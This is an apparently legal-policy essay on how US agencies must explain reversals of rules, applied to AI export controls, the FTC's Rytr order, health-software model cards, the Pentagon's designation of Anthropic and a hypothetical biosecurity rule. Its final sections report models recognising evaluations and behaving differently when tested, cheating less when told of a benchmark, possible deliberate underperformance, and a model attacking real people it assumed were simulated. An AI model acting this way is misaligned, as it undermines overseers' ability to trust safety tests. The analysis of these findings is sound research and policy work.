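Two older studies followed agencies after they lost in court. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990) examined federal appeals court decisions and found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back to agencies. William Jordan (2000) looked only at rules that the D.C. Circuit had remanded as arbitrary between 1985 and 1995, and concluded that agencies managed to carry out their policies in about 80% of those cases.

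The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schuck and Elliott asked what the challenger gained, while Jordan asked whether the agency achieved its aim. Often both sides can be fairly satisfied. For example, an agency might keep its limit on a pollutant but give one industry three more years to meet it. Schuck and Elliott also included orders in individual cases, where an agency may give way more easily than it would on a national rule.

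Neither study was mainly about repeals, and an agency repealing a rule may do worse because it has to act before its administration leaves office, and the old rule is normally back in force while the agency rewrites its explanation. Of the losses in lower courts that Davis Noll tracked, the government appealed only 38%. Almost half of those appeals were still pending in March 2021, two months after the start of a new administration that had little reason to pursue them.

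### Does demanding review slow safety rules?

When judges demand thorough explanations, they also make it harder for agencies to issue safety rules. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst made this criticism in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), a history of NHTSA. Manufacturers challenged the ambitious standards the agency wrote in its early years. In 1972 a court delayed the airbag requirement because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummies precisely enough, and in 1978 another struck down key parts of a standard for truck brakes. Judges were much more willing to uphold recalls, which address defects in cars already on the road. Mashaw and Harfst argue that NHTSA therefore turned from writing standards to ordering recalls, although recalls did far less for safety.

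Other scholars make the same argument about agencies in general and call the effect "ossification". Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise*, notes that these scholars often rely on older studies of two agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. Newer figures don't suggest that rulemaking has stalled. Agencies issued nearly 80 major rules a year in the period that Dimenstein and colleagues studied, and nobody challenged most of them. Jordan's results also suggest that an agency can overcome a typical defeat.

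But these replies are weaker for the agencies that matter most here. Challengers took 76% of EPA's major rules to court, compared with 18% of those from the Department of Health and Human Services. An agency that expects lawsuits over most of its major rules has good reason to hesitate. Counts of finished rules also omit those that officials never proposed because they feared losing in court. Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, observes that very little research has tested even the more basic belief that judicial review of rules protects the public from industry.

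Mashaw and Harfst seem right that the burden is real, and it falls on whoever wants change. The duty to explain helps to keep existing safety rules, but it also slows the writing of new ones. It protected the airbag standard in 1983, but the same sort of review had helped to delay that standard in 1972.

### Should courts ask for less?

To solve this problem, Bolinder (2026) proposes in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that judges defer far more to agencies on policy but hold them strictly to the limits of their statutes. He argues that "arbitrary or capricious" already had a settled meaning when Congress put it into the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946. His main example is a 1936 case about accounting rules for telephone companies, in which Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "error or unwisdom is not equivalent to abuse" and that a court should step in only if an order looked like a whim.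 In a wartime case from 1943, judges let the government freeze the price of a fuel gas while the coal used to make it became more expensive, because the producers hadn't shown that the added cost was more than they could absorb.

The history supports deferential review, but less clearly for repeals. The telephone companies objected to accounting rules that the agency had written under a statute that left such matters to "its discretion". They did not accuse the agency of contradicting findings it had made a few years earlier. *Chenery*, which is from the same period and which Bolinder also accepts, required an agency to defend its action on the reasons it had given. As he points out, Cardozo still went through the companies' objections one by one.

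A better argument for his proposal is that demanding review gives judges room to follow their politics. On claims about poor explanations, Davis Noll found that judges appointed by Republican presidents ruled for the first Trump administration 49% of the time, while judges appointed by Democrats did so 18% of the time. Differences between the cases alone are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Dimenstein and colleagues found that both groups upheld major rules equally often over the whole period, but those rules came from two administrations of each party, so judges who always favored their own side could still produce equal totals.

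Still, the administration lost about half of these claims even before judges appointed by its own party, so politics can't explain all the defeats. It is also unclear how much a more lenient test would change. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of court decisions going back to 1875, raises the possibility that the official standard of deference makes no difference to how often agencies win. If so, judges would keep rejecting repeals when the agency has ignored an obvious question, as all nine justices did over airbags. The wording of the test would matter most in close disputes such as the one over detachable belts, which NHTSA lost by a single vote.

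## Which federal reversals on AI must be explained

The federal government has reversed several AI policies since January 2025, but the duty to explain covers only some of them. The President made one of the reversals himself, and an export law exempts another from ordinary court review. In a third case, the only company with a clear right to object had agreed to the change.

| Reversal | Does the duty to explain apply? | Who could sue over a poor explanation? |
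|---|---|---|
| Revoking President Biden's executive order on AI | No, because the President is not an agency | Nobody, though agencies' later actions may be open to challenge |
| Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule on exports of chips and models | No, because the export statute has its own exemption | Nobody, on that ground |
| Canceling an order against the AI writing tool Rytr | Yes | Hardly anyone, since Rytr consented |
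| Removing transparency requirements for AI in health records software | Yes | People the removal harms, once it is final |
| Treating the AI developer Anthropic as a security risk | Yes | Anthropic, which did sue |

### The revoked executive order

President Biden's October 2023 order directed agencies across the government to manage the risks of AI, including by having the Commerce Department require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other directives. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

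The President did not have to answer earlier findings about the dangers of AI when he revoked the order, as an agency repealing a rule would have. The Administrative Procedure Act does cover the agencies that carried out his instructions, but its coverage matters most when an agency repeals a final rule. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule on regular safety reports in September 2024 and had not finished it when the administration changed. Since an agency can normally drop a proposal with little explanation, one of the order's main safeguards could lapse without the government having to rebut the case for it.

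### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department did have a final rule on AI exports, the AI Diffusion Rule, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required licenses to export advanced AI chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The rule sorted countries into three groups, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomed the repeal. Close allies had free access to chips, China and other embargoed countries had none, and more than 120 countries in between faced caps. When BIS issued the rule, it stated that it had determined these controls were necessary to protect national security.

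Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised to repeal and replace the rule later. The rule remained unrepealed for another eighteen months.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required the department to send it to Congress, which can reject new rules by a fast procedure. The department replied that it had done no more than start the repeal process and tell the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

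GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted half of this, finding that the planned repeal was not yet final but that the decision not to enforce the rule against anyone was, because no further step was pending. GAO contrasted the non-enforcement decision with cases in which an agency sets priorities but leaves people's duties in place. For instance, the Education Department had given student borrowers a year's grace on missed payments, but they still owed the money and the interest. The Commerce Department had also said that its policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to present the policy as a purely internal matter.

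GAO's conclusion mainly helped legislators. It gave companies and citizens no way to challenge the department's reasons, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether an agency has complied with the Act. Exporters still had to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about how far to follow a rule that was legally in force but that nobody was enforcing.

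### What the press release swept away

The Diffusion Rule also incorporated an older safeguard and moved it to a different section of the regulations. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. Once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether this requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026).

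BIS settled the matter only a year later, on May 31, 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that the requirement remained in full force, as Crowell & Moring (2026) put it. It was unclear how many chips had gone to such companies in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

This resembles NHTSA's mistake with airbags. The department objected to a new worldwide licensing system, but its announcement covered the whole rule, including a requirement it evidently wanted to keep. Someone drafting a formal repeal must go through the rule part by part, and would probably have noticed this. The duty to explain can therefore protect an agency from its own oversights, even if no one sues.

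### The formal repeal

The department took several attempts to write the repeal. It sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) noted that the official agenda had described the project as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and replacing them with a more streamlined framework. But the draft went well beyond a repeal. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that it would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. A former official quoted by Republic World (2026) thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI supremacy with national security.

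BIS finally repealed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, as part of a larger rule that tightens other controls. Exporters now need a license to supply data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. The repeal removed the caps on other countries and the control on model weights.

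This time BIS separated the parts, keeping both a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The repeal took effect at once, with comments open until January 19, 2027. An ordinary agency would have needed good cause to act first and take comments later. BIS did not, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of what it does under that statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The same exemption stops a court from setting the repeal aside as arbitrary and capricious. Someone could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, but in neither case would the court assess the quality of BIS's reasons.

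If the ordinary duty had applied, a court would have looked for a separate reason for dropping the control on model weights. The department's public objections to the Diffusion Rule were mostly about the harm to American industry and its leadership in AI, and allies had complained about the limits on chips. Those objections may well justify dropping the caps, but they don't obviously show that a foreign buyer should be able to obtain the weights of a frontier model without a license. The court would also have wanted the department to address the 2025 determination that the controls were necessary.

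BIS noted in the repeal that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). That weakens any claim of reliance on the rule, but under *State Farm* it would not have excused BIS from the rest of its duty to explain the repeal.

A challenger might also have asked whether these reasons were the Bureau of Industry and Security's own, since the Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency that issues a rule to exercise its own judgment. The bureau's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

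The argument for the export exemption is good when the government tightens controls. If BIS proposed a new restriction and then took comments for two months, exporters would rush to ship chips before it took effect. The argument is much weaker for a repeal, since advance notice of looser controls gives exporters a reason to wait. But Congress wrote the exemption to cover both, so Congress is the main check on a repeal here.

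### The order against Rytr

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no such exemption. In December 2025 it canceled an order it had issued a year earlier against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce consumer reviews.

In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, and of unfairly offering a tool that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard to their accuracy. According to Hogan Lovells, the agency alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's "likely only use" was to help create fake ones. Rytr settled and accepted an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Two commissioners dissented.

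In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC, now chaired by Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, voted 2–0 to cancel the ban.

FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* does fairly well on some of the questions that courts ask. The Commission openly admitted the change and quoted the earlier dissents. Its main reason was also broad enough to cover the whole ban. It found that the 2024 complaint did not describe a violation of the law, because the FTC had not alleged any of the following:

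- Rytr had written deceptive material itself.
- The tool was deceptive by nature. The complaint even acknowledged that people could use it for an honest first draft.
- Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers were using the reviews to deceive people.

The FTC also rejected the unfairness claim, because the complaint showed no likely injury to consumers and did not weigh the tool's benefits. If all this is right, a milder order, such as a limit on how many reviews each customer could generate, would have had no legal basis either. The FTC therefore avoided NHTSA's mistake of rescinding a rule without considering an obvious alternative.

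The FTC dealt less well with the earlier facts. It found that its complaint was inadequate and concluded from this that Rytr "did not violate" the law, but an inadequate complaint doesn't prove that the company did nothing wrong. The agency had investigated Rytr and could have explained whether its files showed that customers had posted fake reviews. It also described the heaviest users as generating "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, which is well below the figure Hogan Lovells gives. A court might excuse this because the case settled and the FTC had made only allegations, and it is unclear whether the rule about contradicting earlier findings covers allegations.

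The FTC also concluded that the ban gave consumers no benefit, because it did not correct any violation. That follows only as a matter of law. The FTC did not examine the factual question of whether the ban had kept fake reviews off the internet. It also did not discuss anyone who might have relied on the ban, such as honest businesses competing with rivals that buy fake reviews, though probably few people had relied heavily on an order that was only a year old.

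The duty to explain applied, but these gaps will probably never matter in court. FTC procedure gives only the company under an order thirty days to object before the agency changes it, and Rytr, which gained from the change, agreed to it and waived that right. A shopper or a rival business that sued would need to show that canceling the ban had caused it a concrete injury, which would be very hard when many other AI tools can write reviews.

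### AI in health records software

The health department's proposal is much closer to an ordinary repeal. In 2024, after notice and comment, the department adopted a rule that required developers of certified health records software to give users information about the AI tools in it. This information, often called a "model card", includes how a tool works, what data went into it and how well it performed in tests. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulatory package known as HTI-5.

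Nobody can sue over a proposal, but any final rule that removes the model cards has to meet the full test. The department would have to say whether it still believes, as it did in 2024, that users need this information to judge whether a tool is safe and fair. It would also have to give reasons that fit each part of the old rule it removes. If it found that doctors rarely open the cards, that might justify no longer displaying them to doctors, but a hospital's purchasing committee could still need them to choose between two tools for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Keeping the cards for buyers would be an alternative within the existing policy.

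Reliance is easier to show here than in the Rytr case. A hospital may have stopped demanding test results in its contracts because federal rules already required them, and software companies have spent money producing the cards. The companies might be glad to stop producing them, but the hospital would have to reopen its contracts. The hospital would also have a better chance than a shopper of proving the injury it needs to sue.

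### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Courts have examined an agency's reasons most closely in a dispute over the limits that Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, placed on its model Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Its terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, accepted those limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

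That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

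Anthropic sued, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favor. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) applies *State Farm* and the census case to the designation. Lin found several faults in the department's explanation:

- **Alternatives.** By statute, the secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase, but the record contained no discussion of any such measure. The department could, for instance, have removed Claude from its systems through normal purchasing rules.
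- **Evidence.** A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this.
- **Shifting reasons.** Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17 but dropped it a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.
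- **Pretext.** Michael's memo came one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Inadequate explanation was therefore one of several grounds for the decision. Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing, and misread a statute about covert sabotage. Any one of these would have defeated the designation. The department might have struggled to give better reasons, since it had approved Claude with the same restrictions and recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute.

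The government asked the judge to remand the designation without vacating it. She refused because the errors concerned the substance of the decision. Her provisional block on the designation had also been in place since March, and the government had not shown that the block had caused any harm.

Her ruling also shows that the duty can apply to agencies even when it does not apply to the President. Trump was not a party, so Lin did not review his reasons, only the orders that agencies issued to carry out his instruction. She found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had taken final action without legal authority, although the government called the orders "internal IT housekeeping". She did not find against five others, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had reached a final decision. So an agency that quietly suspends a service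 while it waits for instructions may be harder to challenge than one that announces a permanent ban.

### The other designation

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and Anthropic had to challenge that decision in the D.C. Circuit, where it again argued that the designation was arbitrary. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

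The same dispute has thus produced opposite rulings. They don't formally conflict, since the statutes differ, but they suggest that the outcome depends about as much on a court's willingness to defer on national security as on the quality of the explanation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry group CCIA, argues that the decision widens the range of conduct that can make a contractor a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

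Lin's ruling helped Anthropic less than it might have because the second designation survived. After her decision, Michael insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Anthropic was considering a further appeal of the September ruling. The government was expected to appeal the August one, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

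Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have obliged the Pentagon to accept the restrictions. Lin stressed that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The case limits only how the government can punish a company for keeping a safeguard. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Because these were contract terms, not federal rules, the Act did not require anyone to explain why they were no longer needed.

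### Safeguards that rest on promises

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it consists of voluntary commitments by AI companies. If a company promised to let outsiders test its models before release and later stopped, or if the White House told the companies they no longer had to allow such testing, no agency would have rescinded a rule, so a court would probably have nothing to set aside.

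If an agency wrote such a promise into a regulation or a license, the Administrative Procedure Act would apply to its removal, because the removal would be the agency's own act. A promise made in guidance would be less secure, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether the change-in-position doctrine covers guidance.

An agency might also cite the Accord when repealing a binding rule, arguing that it no longer needs to require safety tests because the companies have promised to run them. Under *State Farm*, it would have to show that the promises cover the same models and dangers as the rule, and explain why it expects companies to keep promises that nobody can enforce. Like car makers' plans for airbags, companies' plans for AI safety may depend on what they expect the government to require. If the companies dropped the tests a year after the repeal, the repeal would still stand,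 and the agency would have to start a new rulemaking to restore the requirement.

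## A worked example: lifting a restriction on a frontier AI model

The following example shows how the five questions work together when the rule is about a frontier AI model. The agency, statute, tests and figures are invented, but the companies and studies used for comparison are real.

Suppose a statute lets an agency restrict the release of AI models that could help people make biological weapons, and requires it to weigh the danger against the benefits of access. The agency's rule applies to models above a risk threshold, which might resemble the lower of the two biology thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model reaches that lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

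Developers may release such a model only with identity checks on users and content filters that block harmful requests. Complying costs them $400 million a year. When the agency adopted the rule, it assumed that the filters would stop 95% of harmful requests and found that identity checks deter most misuse. New tests show that the filters stop only 60%. Nobody has new evidence about the identity checks, but the agency wants to repeal both requirements.

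### What the new result defeats

The tests were about filters, so at most they justify repealing the filter requirement. The identity checks are like the airbags in *State Farm*. The DACA case is an even closer parallel, because this rule required two things together and the agency has found fault with one of them.

Real developers already treat the two safeguards as separable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos through a verification program.

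To see how much each part of the invented rule helps, suppose 1,000 people would each send one harmful request, and identity checks deter 70% of them.

| Safeguards in force | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Both, if filters stop 95% | 15 |
| Both, if filters stop 60% | 120 |
| Identity checks only | 300 |
| Filters only, stopping 60% | 400 |
| Neither | 1,000 |

The filters' poor performance raises the number from 15 to 120, but repealing both requirements raises it to 1,000. These figures assume that people undeterred by an identity check are no better than anyone else at getting past a filter. They are probably better, so the true figure with both safeguards in place would be higher than 120.

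People can also try again after a filter blocks them. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, about 92% of people will get through within five tries. But a developer that checks users' identities can ban someone after the first blocked request, which keeps the figure close to 40%. The identity checks matter more when the filters are weak, so an agency that finds the filters have failed has more reason to keep the checks.

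### Whether better filters would do

The agency also has to discuss requiring better filters. A developer could always have complied with the rule by using a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests, so this option resembles the nondetachable belts. The agency doesn't have to adopt it, but it should find out whether such a filter exists and what it would cost.

It might have a good reason to refuse. Stricter filters also block more harmless requests, and a biology filter that stops vaccine researchers from working is itself harmful. Anthropic accepted this drawback in cybersecurity when it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. It said the filters would continue to block some benign uses. An agency could reasonably weigh the trade-off differently, provided it has figures for how often the filters miss harmful requests and how often they block harmless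 ones.

A commenter might suggest letting developers choose between filters and identity checks, roughly as Anthropic does with its two versions. The old rule never allowed that choice, so the agency may have no duty to raise it unprompted. But if someone proposes it in a serious comment, the agency should respond.

### The two earlier findings

The new result contradicts the 95% figure, so under *Fox* the agency must explain what was wrong with that figure. It can't easily dismiss the figure as an assumption, because it used it to justify a rule costing $400 million a year. The cause of the error also affects whether a better filter would help. If the first tests were too easy, the filters were never very effective and better ones may be possible, but if users have since learned to disguise their requests, a better filter might work for only a few months.

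The agency has to acknowledge that the finding on identity checks still stands. It then needs a reason for giving up a safeguard that it believes works, and the case so far doesn't include one. The $400 million cost is not a sufficient reason, because it covers both requirements. If the filters account for $300 million and the checks for $100 million, the agency has to decide whether the checks are worth $100 million.

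### Reliance and suspension

In the notice of the proposed repeal, the agency should ask who relied on the rule. Developers spent money on identity systems, but most would be glad to stop running them. The firms that supply those systems may have hired staff and borrowed money because of the rule. Less obviously, a company that makes DNA to order might have put off stricter screening of its own customers because it knew that anyone using a powerful model had already shown identification. It would need time to introduce that screening.

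Suspending the filter requirement for six months while developers test better filters would save about $150 million. But the existing filters still stop more than half of harmful requests, and developers can test new ones while the old ones are running. The agency has no doubts that would justify suspending the identity checks.

A suspension might also be impossible to undo. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can switch the filters back on when the suspension ends, but if it publishes the model's weights in the meantime, anyone can keep a copy without filters. The agency would at least have to exclude published weights from the suspension. It would also need a statute that authorizes suspending the rule.

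### Two explanations

Here is an explanation that would probably fail. Bold marks the sentences that make the difference.

> We adopted this rule because we expected content filters to stop 95% of harmful requests. New tests show that they stop 60%. **Since the safeguards do not work as expected, we can no longer justify a cost of $400 million a year.** **We have carefully considered all comments, including those on identity checks and on the interests of people affected by the rule.** **There is substantial uncertainty about whether any restriction on release can prevent misuse.** We therefore repeal the rule.

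The first bold sentence generalizes a finding about filters to "the safeguards". In the second, the agency says it considered identity checks and reliance but doesn't say what it concluded, the same omission the Labor Department made in *Encino*. In the third, the agency cites uncertainty without connecting it to any evidence, and this is hard to reconcile with its own finding that identity checks deter most misuse.

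To write a better explanation, the agency has to do more work. Suppose it investigates and learns that people can now download models with similar biology skills that have no safeguards. It could then write this:

> We are changing our position. We found earlier that filters would stop 95% of harmful requests, and we now find that they stop 60%. **Our first tests used plainly worded requests, but in the new ones testers disguised their requests as an attacker would.** We considered requiring better filters. **The best prototype stopped 80%, but it also blocked one in six ordinary questions from medical researchers.** **The filter tests do not change our finding that identity checks deter most misuse of the models they cover.** We are repealing the checks for a separate reason. **In our tests, 17 of 20 people got equivalent help from models that anyone can download without a check.** The checks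 now prevent much less harm than they did, cost $100 million a year and turn away some legitimate researchers. **We expect the repeal to make some misuse easier, but we judge that the benefits of wider access outweigh this.** **Companies that make DNA to order told us they need nine months to strengthen their own screening, so we will keep the identity checks in force for a year.** We considered suspending the rule instead, but we know of no study under way that would change our conclusion.

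This version would probably survive in court because the agency gives a separate reason for each requirement and admits what it is giving up. A challenger could still argue that the test of 20 people was too small, but a judge would be reluctant to second-guess the agency on that. It also helps that the statute requires the agency to weigh danger against access. If the statute made safety the pre-eminent factor, as the car-safety law did, the sentence about wider access would be much harder to defend.

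### Why a lawful repeal can still be unwise

A court can uphold the second explanation without deciding that the repeal is a good idea. There are at least two serious arguments against the repeal, and the agency could win in court even if both are correct.

If a successful biological attack would do $100 billion of harm, the identity checks would pay for themselves by reducing the chance of an attack by just 0.1 percentage points a year. The agency's evidence can't rule out an effect that small, because three of the 20 testers did not get equivalent help from the downloadable models, and the checks might still stop people like them.

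The other concerns future models. Downloadable models may match the covered ones today, but the repeal also lifts the restriction on the next covered model, which could be far more capable than anything people can download. A cautious official might keep the identity checks for that reason alone. Under narrow review, a judge can't require that caution, but she can require the agency to respond to commenters who ask for it.

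### A newer model with good scores

In a variation on this case, the agency bans the general release of any model above the threshold and allows access only for approved laboratories. A newer model then refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous biology requests in safety tests, and the agency lifts the ban for all models because of that score.

However, a model may recognize a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

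That figure makes a score harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the thought improved the model's behavior, or even that the model concluded it was in a test. If the model in the invented case had the same thought in 96% of its 1,000 runs, only 40 runs would show how it behaves without it. Its overall score would be 99% whether all ten of its failures were among those 40 runs, a 25% failure rate in those runs, or none were.

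Sorting the transcripts would be an easy first step, but it might not be conclusive, because models don't always write down that they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

It is also unclear which way the scores mislead. Some experiments suggest that they make the model look better than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being in a test, and less when researchers added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring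 agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, and a wrong description pushed them the opposite way from a correct one. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because a line about measuring behavior also hints at the purpose of the test.

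So the agency can't simply subtract a few points from every score. Developers' own reports may not settle the question either. Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026) complains in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that the company offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in one investigation because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. An agency that cites improved scores as proof of a safer model is assuming that better training explains them.

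Bad scores deserve more trust than good ones. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model thinks nothing is real. An agency's reasoning would be weak if it excused the failures because the model thought it was in a test, but accepted the passes without question.

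The agency can still rely on the scores. It is responsible for deciding what a test shows about the wider world, as NHTSA was with the seatbelt studies. But test awareness is now a well-known problem, and if the agency never mentions it, a court could easily find that the agency ignored an important aspect of the question.

### Evidence the agency could readily get

*Fox* excuses an agency from obtaining the unobtainable, but much of what is missing here is within reach.

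- **The same tests, described differently.** The agency could rerun them with and without a line stating their purpose. On a small scale, peralice did this within days.
- **Records of real use.** The approved laboratories already use these models, so their developers can compare behavior there with behavior in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of deployed models, simulated deployment and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests.
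- **A look inside the model.** Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect awareness that it doesn't put into words. The agency would need the developer's cooperation, but a developer that wants the ban lifted has every reason to give it.
- **A measure of how much help the model gives.** Refusing requests is different from being unable to help. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, though no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

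Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes those results and agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but he asks what number would have crossed it. An agency should decide that before it runs the test, since otherwise it can call almost any result good enough. It should also check that the model is not underperforming on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and similar risks.

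The agency can say that no experiment could show how many people would attempt an attack if the ban ended. It can also say that testing is slow and expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from the pace of development and the cost of computing power. Slow, expensive testing is a better excuse for imposing a ban with little evidence than for lifting one, because a ban protects the public while the agency waits for results. But if the model would help doctors or researchers, the agency can count the benefits lost by waiting.

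### When the facts change within weeks

AI models change faster than an agency can write a rule, whereas seatbelts changed little between 1977 and 1981. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged it "a substantial step above" that model on tasks with checkable answers. A proposal, a comment period and a final rule would normally take much longer than ten weeks, so the model the agency tested may be out of date by the time it publishes the repeal.

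Findings that support a restriction can go out of date. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. If biology filters improve in the same way, an agency that once found them too crude to allow general release might reasonably decide to allow it. But better filters would also weaken the argument for repealing a filter requirement because of the burden on researchers.

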